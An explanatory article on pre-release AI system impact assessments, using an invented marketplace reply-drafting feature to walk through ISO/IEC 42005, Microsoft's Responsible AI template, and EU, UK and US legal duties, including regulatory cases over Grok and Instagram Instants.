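# System impact assessments before the release of AI products, and how they identify content risks

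## What a system impact assessment is

A system impact assessment is a written examination of how an AI system and its foreseeable uses could affect people, groups and society. The team planning a product writes the assessment before building anything, reviewers approve it, and the team returns to it before release. It borrows from older impact assessments, such as those for the environment, privacy and human rights. For a product that generates text, much of the work is predicting what the product might write, to whom, and with what result.

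An invented example, the "reply drafter", shows what a company risks by skipping this work. The reply drafter is a button in a marketplace app. When a user who has received a message presses it, an outside supplier's model drafts an answer in English or Spanish. Users are 16 or older and can edit each draft before sending it. The button produces 5 million drafts a month and users send 30% of them unedited, so 1.5 million messages a month reach another person as the model wrote them.

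Suppose the supplier has tested its model carefully. The model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, almost never produces a slur, and scores well on published safety tests. The marketplace company connects it and launches. A buyer then complains that a lamp arrived broken. The model receives the conversation but not the order record or the seller's terms. Because apologetic replies to complaints often end with an offer of money, the draft apologises and promises a refund by tonight, though nobody had offered one. The seller is busy and sends it. In another conversation, a seller has been curt for several messages, and the next draft continues in the same tone and calls the buyer a time-waster.

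The supplier's tests could easily miss both failures. The sentence about the refund is polite and harmless on its own, so a tester who saw it without the lamp or the seller's terms would pass it. It does damage because it is false in this conversation and a person with money at stake relies on it.

### The basic terms

The *system* is the whole product as people encounter it: the model, its instructions, the data sources, the filters, the interface and any human review. A *feature* is one function of a product, such as drafting a reply or summarising messages. The reply drafter is a feature of the marketplace app, and how it works depends partly on whether the seller reads a draft before sending it.

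A *harm* is damage to somebody's interests, such as lost money, an injury or a humiliation. *Impact* also includes good effects. For example, the reply drafter has an impact on a seller who speaks only Spanish and can now answer buyers in English. If an assessment leaves out benefits like hers, reviewers have nothing to weigh the harms against.

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023), an international standard for organisations that provide or use AI, defines *risk* very broadly as the "effect of uncertainty", whether good or bad. A note adds that people often express risk as a combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood. Product teams mostly use the word for harmful effects, and want to know how badly something could hurt a person and how likely that is.

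*Content risk* is the possibility that what a system writes, or fails to write, harms someone. Omissions are easy to overlook. For example, if a buyer reports that a second-hand heater is giving off sparks, a draft reply that apologises and offers a discount contains nothing objectionable, but it fails to tell the buyer to unplug the heater.

### Why the model alone is not enough

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. The team planning Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions, worried about users who leave out details. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, and then even a factually correct answer may not suit that person. The team addressed this in the product's design by having the service ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent. Testing the model's medical knowledge with complete,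 well-phrased questions would not have revealed the problem.

Testing the model alone can also make a product look worse than it is. When Microsoft tried out its image generator MAI-Image-1 with every external safeguard switched off, hostile prompts drew some harmful images from it. The developers then switched on filters for requests and for finished images, which performed well apart from some edge cases. A later review of child safety turned up a subtler difficulty. A request for "people jumping on a trampoline" does not mention children, yet the picture may contain them. The team made the filtering more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures as well. Microsoft added further safeguards when it put the successor model, MAI-Image-2, on its platform for developers, and others again for consumer products. The raw model's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what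 a member of the public will see. (The account is Microsoft's own and has few figures in it, so it is better evidence of where safeguards sit than of how well they work.)

A more general reason is that generative applications now often combine several models with outside tools and data. Microsoft concludes that evaluating models one at a time is less effective at catching problems that arise from the combination. The company's own pre-release reviews covered nearly 2,500 features and products between July 2025 and June 2026.

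The supplier's tests are still useful. If a model readily writes slurs, every product that uses it inherits that fault, and the supplier is well placed to find it first. It is therefore sensible to test both the model and the whole product. Version 2 of the *Responsible AI Standard* (Microsoft, 2022), the company's internal rules for building AI products, took this approach in its fairness requirements. Teams had to name any components they would evaluate "in addition to the whole system".

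### How it differs from other reviews

A company with a legal department and a security team already runs several reviews, and a product manager may reasonably ask whether one of them is enough. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of a standard published later that year, lists abbreviations for business, environmental, financial, human rights, privacy and security impact assessments. Four kinds of review are most likely to be used instead of a system impact assessment, and each has a different purpose.

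| Review | Question | Whose interests it protects |
|---|---|---|
| System impact assessment | Whom could this product help or harm, and how? | Everyone the product affects, including people who never chose to use it |
| Model evaluation | How does the model behave on a set of test inputs? | Mainly those of the companies that build on the model, and of their users indirectly |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | What risks does this use of personal data create for people, and how can the company reduce them? | The people whom the data describes |
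| Audit | Does the organisation or product meet stated criteria? | Those who rely on the criteria, such as customers or regulators |
| Business risk review | What could cost the company money, customers or a lawsuit? | The company's |

European and UK data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data. For the reply drafter, a DPIA would cover the transfer of buyers' messages to an outside supplier and how long the supplier keeps them. It might never cover the false refund, since the buyer can lose money even if the company handles all its data properly.

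ISO/IEC define an audit as a "systematic and independent process" of gathering evidence and judging it objectively against criteria, so the result depends on those criteria. An auditor can establish that the marketplace company followed its own release procedure exactly. But if the procedure has no step for checking promises about money, the reply drafter will pass the audit without that check.

An impact assessment is most easily confused with a business risk review because the methods are so similar. In both, people list what could go wrong, rate each item and decide what to do. Some items appear on both lists, such as a false refund promise, which may well lead to a dispute that the company pays for. The difference shows in the case of the insulted buyer. If she closes the app without complaining, she costs the company almost nothing, so her case belongs near the bottom of a list ordered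 by cost to the business. In an impact assessment, the harm is rated by its effect on her.

The reviews can still share material. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the system impact assessment can use the same description of where messages go. Harms to users also belong in the company's risk register, provided someone has first rated them from the users' perspective.

### The international standards

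The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42005, a standard for AI system impact assessments, in May 2025. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is the British edition. The standard is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. According to its scope statement, it "provides guidance", so organisations can choose whether to follow it and how closely.

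The two substantive parts of the main text are clauses 5 and 6. Clause 5 describes the assessment process, including when to assess, how wide the scope should be, who is responsible, and which thresholds mark a use as sensitive or restricted. It then covers analysis, approval and later monitoring. Clause 6 describes the document that the process produces. It starts with the system, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses. It then covers the data, the algorithms and models, the places and languages in which people will use the system, and the parties it affects directly or indirectly. It ends with benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse, and the measures that address them. Information about the model is one heading among several, while the subclause on benefits and harms is the longest in clause 6, at about three pages.

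Five annexes follow, all of them informative, which means they contain no requirements. Annexes A and B explain how to use the standard alongside ISO's standards on AI management and AI risk management. Annex C is a taxonomy of harms and benefits, Annex D covers aligning the assessment with other kinds of assessment, and Annex E gives an example template. No heading in the table of contents is specifically about generated text. The standard applies to systems that sort job applications as well as those that draft replies, so a team working on a text feature has to supply its own list of the ways text can hurt people.

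The companion standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. It lists what an organisation "shall" do, whereas the final draft of 42005 uses "should" and "can". An outside certifier can therefore check a company against 42001. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot among the products for which the company holds a certificate.

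Impact assessment appears twice in the requirements of 42001, under planning and under operation, each time under a separate heading from risk assessment. A company needs a process for impact assessments to be certified, and 42005 gives advice on how to do them well. 42001 defines an impact assessment as a process by which an organisation has "identified, evaluated and addressed" the impacts on people, while under the definition in 42005 the organisation need only have "considered" them. The stricter definition is the better one to work to, because a team can consider the risk that a product will falsely promise refunds and still release it without addressing the problem.

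A 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a working process for managing AI. It is much weaker evidence about any single feature, since a certified company can still write a poor assessment of its reply drafter.

### Why the work comes early

In the final draft of 42005, ISO/IEC advise each organisation to decide for itself when to assess and in what depth, taking into account the law, its contracts and the level of risk. Microsoft's 2022 Standard was more specific. Under requirement A1.1, teams had to complete an impact assessment near the start of the work, "typically when defining the product vision and requirements", and record it in the company's own template. Under requirement A1.2, reviewers had to review the finished assessment and give all the necessary approvals before development started.

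Microsoft gave no reason for these two requirements, but the reply drafter illustrates a possible one. While the feature is still being planned, the team can decide to have it read the seller's refund terms, to hide the button in conversations about complaints, or to launch in English and add Spanish once there are Spanish-speaking testers. Each of these decisions takes a meeting or two. Six months later, the supplier's contract is signed, the interface is finished and marketing has a launch date, so the easiest remedy left is a filter that tries to catch false promises after the model has written them.

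The team's first ratings are informed guesses, because at this early stage it has no drafts to read and no users to watch. It therefore has to update the assessment later. Microsoft's 2022 rules provided for updates before each new release stage, and for testing some matters, such as whether people could oversee the system effectively, on a near-release version. The team can use an early assessment to decide what to design against and what to test later, but not as evidence that the product is safe.

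Those rules are no longer current, because Microsoft announced in September 2026 that it had re-engineered the Standard. The new version has one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for outside applications that it deploys. Each has core requirements that always apply and further ones for particular scenarios, such as AI that acts on a user's behalf. Microsoft has described this structure publicly, but the 2022 text appears to be the latest that outsiders can read in full, so it is unclear whether A1.1 and A1.2 remain in their old form. The new version still favors early work. Its first core requirement for each type of technology is to "know" it, which means finding out which capabilities or uses need extra assessment so that teams can plan for that work from the start.

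For a feature like the reply drafter, the work runs in this order:

1. Find out whether the law or company policy requires an assessment.
2. Describe the feature, its users and its setting.
3. List the people it could harm and how, including through foreseeable misuse.
4. Rate each risk and choose safeguards, the measures that make a harm rarer or milder.
5. Write a test for each risk and run it on the working system.
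6. Have named people decide on release, with the remaining risks in front of them.
7. Update the assessment when the product, or its use, changes.

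## When the law requires an assessment before release

The team planning the reply drafter first has to find out whether the law requires it to assess the feature. This depends mainly on the size of the marketplace, whether its users see each other's content, and the personal data involved. Whether the feature uses AI matters less. The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act both require some companies to assess new features before launch, with or without AI, while the assessment duty in the EU's AI Act does not apply to most consumer text features.

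### Very large services in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires assessments only from the largest services. The European Commission designates a service as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine" once it reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about one resident in ten.

The duty is in Article 34, and *Digital Services Act* (2022), a page from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, gives the main wording. Providers must look for "systemic risks" that come from the design of the service, its "related systems", or the way people use it. These risks include the spread of illegal content; damage to elections, public security, minors and people's well-being; and harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and a high level of consumer protection. Providers must consider how severe and how probable each risk is.

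The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers of very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks once a year, and also before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 34 does not say how large an impact has to be to count as critical, so the provider judges this first. If it considers a new feature minor, it can launch the feature and leave it for the next annual assessment, at the risk that the Commission will later disagree.

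Under Article 35, a provider that finds a risk must reduce it with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The provider must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, as the trade publication PPC Land points out, since removing too much lawful content is also a harm. Under Article 42, providers send their reports to the Commission and a national regulator on completion, but have until three months after the independent auditors report to publish them, according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. The public may therefore read about a feature's risks long after its launch. For a breach, the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and periodic penalty payments, according to the EU's Transition Pathways site.

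The Commission brought a chatbot under these rules on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, but many more people chat with the model, which does not always search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess under Article 34. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the designation to cover only "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves".

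Suppose ChatGPT gives someone dangerous advice about a medicine. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess that risk when the answer draws on web pages, but perhaps not when the model answers from its training alone, even though the harm to someone who follows the advice is the same. The Commission has not yet settled the disagreement.

### Online services in the UK

The UK's basic duty has no size threshold. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a "user-to-user service" as one where users may encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. A marketplace with listings and private messages fits that definition. The service must also have links to the UK. According to the communications regulator Ofcom, it does if a significant number of its users are there or if the UK is one of its target markets. Search services have similar duties.

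Section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires providers of user-to-user services to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content and to keep it up to date. Before making "any significant change" to the service's design or operation, they must carry out a further assessment of that change. According to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, the provider of a new service has three months after launch to complete its first assessment. A start-up could therefore lawfully launch with an AI drafting button and assess it afterwards, but an established marketplace would have to assess the same button before adding it if it counted as a significant change.

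The Act is fairly specific about the contents. The provider must examine:

- who uses the service and in what ways
- how likely users are to encounter each kind of "priority" illegal content, taking each kind separately
- how likely people are to use the service to commit or facilitate certain crimes
- which functions make any of this easier
- how severe the resulting harm could be
- how the design of the service, including its business model, raises or lowers the risk

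A separate duty, in section 11, covers risks to children on services that children are likely to use.

These rules cover AI-generated text that one user sends to another. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the law treats AI output shared on a regulated service as user-generated content. Ofcom (2026) stated in February that the Act does not regulate a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The Act therefore covers a draft from the reply drafter once a seller sends it to a buyer, but it may not cover a private conversation with a companion app, even if the app encourages self-harm.

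Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom can also give a company a last opportunity to comply. It did this after objecting to Snapchat's assessment of illegal content, and Snapchat produced a substantially revised version.

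### Instagram Instants

Ofcom is now testing the pre-launch duty on an Instagram feature unrelated to generative AI. The feature, Instants, launched in May 2026 and lets users share photos that disappear after one viewing. On 6 October, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Instagram's owner, Meta, had adequately assessed the risks before launch. It was the regulator's first investigation of Meta under the Act, according to Fox (2026).

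Instagram's Instants feature sends a photo as soon as the user takes it, with an "undo" button. The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026) reports that many people did not realise this and sent pictures they had meant only as a test. Ofcom is asking about illegal content and risks to children, but the accidental photos show how much can depend on a small decision about a button. George Lusty, Ofcom's enforcement director, said that "significant changes to platforms must be risk assessed before they're launched".

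A Meta spokesperson said the company had carried out a risk analysis of the feature and briefed Ofcom several times before launch, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*. Meta also points to safeguards in the design of Instants, which has no public feed and blocks screenshots, forwarding and resharing. If Meta did carry out the analysis before launch, the dispute is over whether it was "suitable and sufficient". Ofcom has opened an investigation but has not found a breach.

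The case matters to anyone adding a feature to an existing service. Most companies will have a slide deck, a privacy review and some meeting notes, and Ofcom's eventual decision may indicate whether this is enough. Ofcom (2026) had already said in March that it expected platforms to notify it that they had assessed significant updates before deploying them, and it specifically mentioned new AI tools used by children.

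### X and Grok

The most serious test of these duties concerns Grok, an AI chatbot made by xAI that people can use on its own or inside the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used it to produce and share sexualised images of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

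Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator was examining whether X had properly assessed the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, and whether it had protected users from both. In *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), the law firm Katten understands this to include whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before introducing or modifying Grok. The duty to assess that risk took effect only on 16 March 2025, so Ofcom's case on this point is likely to depend on what X changed after that day and whether each change was significant.

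On 26 January the Commission opened its own proceedings under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two issues. The first is whether X diligently assessed and reduced the systemic risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The second is whether X carried out a special assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact on its risk profile, and sent the Commission the report. The Commission added that the risks "seem to have materialised". It also extended an investigation begun in December 2023 to look further at how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, which choose the posts that people see.

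The Commission presumably knows whether it received the special report, so that question should be relatively easy to answer. It would be harder to establish that, when X deployed Grok's functions, they were likely to have a critical impact. The images that appeared later are strong evidence of what could go wrong, but the duty concerns what X should have foreseen.

Vergnolle, summarising her own forthcoming study, reports that X had produced three annual risk assessments under the DSA and that none of them mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. She distinguishes three variants of Grok, examines the corporate and technical links between X and the company that made it, and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and so belonged in the reports. She rejects the argument a company in X's position might make, that a chatbot made by another company lies outside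 its service. This is one scholar's interpretation, and the Commission had not ruled on the question when she wrote. But the omission is easy to check in the published reports, and it shows a weakness in self-assessment, because a company can produce a report every year that leaves out its riskiest feature.

She also criticized what the reports did contain. On child protection, they dealt mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X had suitable controls. That rating may have been defensible for a social network without an image generator. Adding one changes how much of this material people can produce and who can produce it, so the old rating was no longer reliable.

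The main evidence of X's own position is those reports and its actions after the images had spread. The reports describe the risk as "managed". On 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its case, X announced "technological measures" that restricted Grok's editing and generation of images of real people in revealing clothing. Some of the limits applied only where such images are illegal. Simmons & Simmons expected these measures to reduce X's exposure from then on. The measures do not establish whether X met its duties earlier, and they raise the question of why it had not built the limits in from the start.

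UK law did not fully cover the standalone version of Grok. Ofcom had considered investigating xAI as well, but said in February that it was "currently unable" to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service because of the way the Act treats chatbots. It was still considering, however, whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. The same model could therefore produce the same image in two places, but the duty to assess illegal content applied only where people could share it with other users.

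On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its case against X to illegal content. It had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without verified ages could still reach pornography behind X's age gates, but this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom set aside the duties concerning children without a finding. The case still covers the duty to assess illegal content, so Ofcom may yet decide whether X should have examined Grok beforehand. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. On 3 December Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided. Almost a year after the images appeared, neither regulator had announced whether X broke the law by failing to assess Grok.

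### Personal data

In February the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a further investigation into X and xAI. The ICO is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully in developing and deploying Grok, and whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful images. Data protection law applies to almost any organisation that handles information about people, so regulators can use it to act against companies that the Online Safety Act does not cover.

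Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the equivalent article in UK law require a "controller" to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the reply drafter, this is the marketplace company, even though the supplier runs the model. New technology, large volumes of data and data about children make a high risk more likely. Some cases always require a DPIA, such as large-scale processing of health data.

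A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the company must consult the regulator before it starts processing. A company that fails to carry out a required DPIA can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the EU rules, and up to £8.7 million or 2% in the UK. The UK regulator, the ICO, has examined a DPIA for a consumer chatbot, Snap's My AI.

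For a small company, the DPIA may well be the only one of these duties that requires work before launch, but it can miss harms such as the false refund.

### Why the EU AI Act misses most text features

Article 27 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment", but the duty is narrower than its name suggests. It applies to "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, and the text in Springlex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) sets two conditions that most consumer products do not meet.

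Article 27 of the Act requires the assessment only for "high-risk" systems, which here means those in areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The organisation using the system must also be a public body or a private provider of public services. Banks and insurers are the main exception, since the article also covers anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city that used a language model to help decide who receives housing benefit would probably have to carry out the assessment. A marketplace that used AI to draft messages about lamps would not, because the feature is not high-risk and the company does not provide a public service.

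The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 27, now apply to systems in the listed areas from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendments also changed the assessment itself. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, describes the result as "greater allowances" for organisations that have to carry it out. The 2024 wording is therefore still a guide to the duty's scope, but no longer to its details.

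Other parts of the AI Act do affect text features. For example, since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to the law firm Cooley's summary of the amendments. A company can comply by adding a label, without assessing what its chatbot might say.

A new prohibition in the Act gives providers good reason to carry out an assessment that Article 27 does not require. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers images, video and audio rather than ordinary text. A provider can break it without intending its product for that purpose, if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result of the product's design and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, taking foreseeable misuse into account. A provider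 that has never examined how people might misuse its product will find it hard to show that its safeguards were adequate.

### The United States

As of early December 2026, no federal statute required companies in general to assess a consumer text feature before release, though state laws cover parts of the field. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A catastrophe is roughly a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The reply drafter's supplier might have to comply, but the marketplace would not, and a false promise of a refund falls far below the threshold.

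California's privacy regulations are more likely to matter. They require businesses above a certain size to complete a risk assessment before starting certain uses of personal data, including the use of sensitive data. State law counts the contents of mail, email and text messages as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient. Messages between a buyer and a seller inside an app may fall under that definition, so a marketplace with Californian users should get legal advice on this. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state later postponed, is about AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, and drafting a reply to a buyer is not that kind of decision.

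### The duties applied to the reply drafter

Suppose the marketplace already operates in the EU, the UK and California. Some of its users may be 16 or 17, and the UK's Online Safety Act counts them as children. The table shows which duties would apply before the company adds the button, and how much each would help with the harms described earlier: the false refund, the insult to the buyer and the missing warning about the heater.

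| Duty | Must the company assess the reply drafter before release? | Harms the assessment would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Only if the Commission has designated the marketplace as very large, and the feature is likely to have a critical impact on its risks | Potentially broad. False refunds could count as a risk to consumer protection, if they happen often enough to be systemic |
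| Online Safety Act, sections 9 and 11 | Yes, if the button is a significant change. At 5 million drafts a month, the company would be wise to treat it as one | Fraudsters using drafts to deceive buyers, illegal threats, and content harmful to users of 16 and 17. A refund promised by mistake, or a missing safety warning, would probably fall outside |
| DPIA under EU and UK data protection law | Very probably, because the feature sends private messages to an outside model on a large scale and some users are minors | Misuse, leaks and excessive storage of messages. The team could include the effects of false or insulting drafts, but might easily overlook them |
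| AI Act, Article 27 | No. The feature is not high-risk and the company does not provide a public service | None |
| US federal law | No general duty | None |
| California's privacy regulations | Possibly, if the messages count as sensitive data | Mainly risks to privacy |

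## Setting the scope and describing the feature

A company has to decide how closely to examine each new feature, whether or not the law requires an assessment. Triage is a short screening that determines whether a feature gets a light or a full assessment. A light assessment can be a single page that records what the feature does and why it needs no further work. A full one takes several meetings, and reviewers can send it back.

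New Zealand's statistics agency, Stats NZ, offers government bodies an *Algorithm Threshold Assessment Questionnaire* for deciding whether a project needs a full assessment. If the official completing it concludes that the project is "low risk", no further assessment is necessary. If the official finds material impacts or risks to sensitive information, a full assessment is required. At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of factual questions about a planned release, and an automatic process selects the requirements that apply to it. The company has added quality checks to make sure the selection is right.

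Factual questions work well here because colleagues can check the answers. A product manager with a launch date in March will be tempted to answer no to "Is this feature risky?", but has much less room to be optimistic about "Can people under 18 use it?" For a text feature, a company might ask:

- Will anyone other than the user read the text?
- Can the text go out without a person changing it?
- Can people under 18 use the feature?
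- Does the model receive private messages or other personal data?
- Could the conversation turn to money, health, safety, housing or work?

The answer to all five questions is yes for the reply drafter, so it needs a full assessment. Most of the answers would be no for a button that suggests titles for a user's own shopping lists.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a form that the company has released to the public, includes a stricter screen for what it calls sensitive uses. It has three triggers, and the company still used the same three in 2026. A team must report a system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI if its use or misuse could:

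- affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare benefits
- cause a person significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights

The reply drafter meets the injury trigger because a buyer who isn't warned about the sparking heater may leave it plugged in. Whether the feature could affect life opportunities depends on what people advertise. If the marketplace lists rooms to let, a draft that turns an applicant away affects where she can live. The false refund meets none of the three triggers, because losing the price of a lamp is neither an injury nor a lost life opportunity. The triggers cover harms that are serious for one person, so a company that used no other screen would miss a feature that costs thousands of people a little money each.

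The human rights trigger is the hardest to apply. Microsoft notes that AI can affect "nearly every internationally recognized human right". Read literally, that would cover almost any product that handles private messages, but staff probably read it more narrowly. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, about one for every five or six of its reviews of generative AI releases. Microsoft's example for the human rights trigger is a camera system in public places that could restrict people's right to assemble.

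### One assessment per feature or per product

Many companies release features too quickly to assess each use of AI separately. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a study from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies. It reports that an increasing number of companies write one assessment for a group of similar uses. Colorado's 2024 AI law allowed the same for "a comparable set" of systems. But Berrick found little guidance on when two uses are similar enough to share an assessment.

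A single assessment for the whole marketplace app would save time, and it could reveal problems that arise between features. Suppose the app also summarises long conversations. If a summary leaves out the word "not", a reply based on it will be wrong too, and two teams that each assess only their own feature may never notice the error. But a document covering search, payments, listings and messages might give the reply drafter only one paragraph. It can also omit a new feature altogether, as X's annual reports did with Grok.

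Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), which accompanies the template, suggests dividing the work by intended use. An intended use specifies who will use the system, for what task and in what setting. Teams can group similar people doing similar tasks in similar places as one intended use, but should separate different tasks because they are likely to cause different harms. Teams then answer eight of the template's questions separately for each intended use.

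This suits the marketplace, which can write one description of the app, covering the supplier, the languages and the route that messages take, and attach a separate part for each intended use. The reply drafter has at least two uses. Before a sale, people use it to answer questions about an item. Afterwards, sellers use it to answer complaints, which is where the false refund occurs. A team that described the feature only as "helping users reply to messages" could easily test it on questions about the size of a lamp and never on complaints.

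### Who takes part

No single employee is likely to foresee that the model will offer refunds it has no information about. An engineer knows what information the model receives, and a support agent knows how sellers usually answer complaints. They have to meet, or at least comment on the same document, before either can predict the error.

The product manager usually leads, and Berrick found that product teams and business units have the most prominent role in identifying intended uses. For the reply drafter, the manager would also need an engineer, a lawyer who can say when a promise in a message binds the seller, and someone from the policy team that writes the marketplace's rules for users. People who know the affected groups should also take part, which here means support agents who settle disputes, Spanish speakers from the countries where the feature will launch, and someone who works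 with teenagers.

Microsoft advises teams to hold at least one session for each of the guide's activities, which include defining uses, listing the people affected and finding harms. One team usually completes the questionnaire and is expected to consult the others, but Berrick reports that departments can remain isolated, so a privacy team with years of experience in assessments may never share it. One company instead sent certain questions directly to its technical and legal staff because it knew that the team in charge might lack the expertise to answer them.

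The author should not be the only reviewer. Someone who has spent months planning a feature wants it to launch, and will tend to overlook the same problems when reviewing the document as when writing it. The Australian Government's *Basic information* therefore requires one officer to complete the assessment and another to approve it, including its risk ratings. Stats NZ also has separate entries for the author and the approver. Microsoft's template requires only that the product manager check that the form is complete, and leaves any further approvals to the organisation's own rules. Since the product manager may well have written the form, a company that borrows the template should add a second reviewer from outside the team.

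### Microsoft's template, question by question

The template dates from June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and some of its questions are better suited to systems that classify or predict than to systems that generate text. It is still a useful example because all its questions are public. Its five parts cover the system, its intended uses, its possible adverse effects, its data, and a summary of harms with ideas for reducing them.

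The team first explains the system and its purpose in plain language. In the guide, Microsoft asks who the user is, how that person does the task today, and how the system would improve on it. Comparing the system with how the task is done today is especially useful for finding content risks. For example, a seller who types her own reply knows whether she has offered a refund. When the model writes the reply, it does so without her knowledge of the offer, so the team should state in the assessment what replaces that knowledge.

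The guide has ten prompts for finding stakeholders, the people whom the system affects. Six cover people who deal with the system directly, such as its users, its developers and malicious actors. The other four cover people it affects indirectly, such as bystanders and communities. The buyer who receives a draft doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, since she neither uses the feature nor is near someone who does. Microsoft says that the exact category is not important, and the team should add her as a stakeholder. She is the person most likely to suffer from a false or insulting message. The guide also has a disclosure question about who will be "exposed to" a system that imitates human interaction. This question is relevant to the buyer because she probably thinks the seller wrote the message.

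Microsoft wants each language listed with its region, such as British English. "Spanish" is too vague for the reply drafter, because a draft that uses the verb *coger* to tell a buyer when she can pick up the lamp is ordinary in Spain but vulgar in Mexico. Location also determines which laws apply and which testers the company needs.

The question about the role of humans has five possible answers, ranging from people fixing faults only when the system alerts them to the system doing nothing until a person approves. The reply drafter formally fits the last answer, because the app sends nothing until the user presses a button. But users send 30% of drafts unedited, and while some of them have read the draft and liked it, others may not have read it. The template has no question about how carefully people check, so the team should add one and plan to measure how long a draft stays on the screen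 before the user sends it.

Two further questions concern complexity. Microsoft gives spell-checking as an example of a simple task, completing a word or phrase as someone types as a moderately complex one, and generating prose from a user's prompts as a complex one. People would find it hard to agree on the best answer to a complex task, and there "may be no clearly incorrect answer". This is only partly true of replies. People will disagree about how warm an apology should be, but a reply that mentions a refund nobody offered is clearly incorrect. The team should separate claims it can check against facts from matters of tone, because the two need different tests.

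The setting can also be simple, moderately complex or complex. Microsoft's examples are a controlled research environment, a workplace where people write professionally, and a social media platform where language changes quickly. In a complex setting, people may have little time or attention, and mistakes can be hard to correct. Messages between strangers on a marketplace are much closer to social media than to office email. The team can take a "complex" answer as a warning that a small set of tidy test messages will not represent real use.

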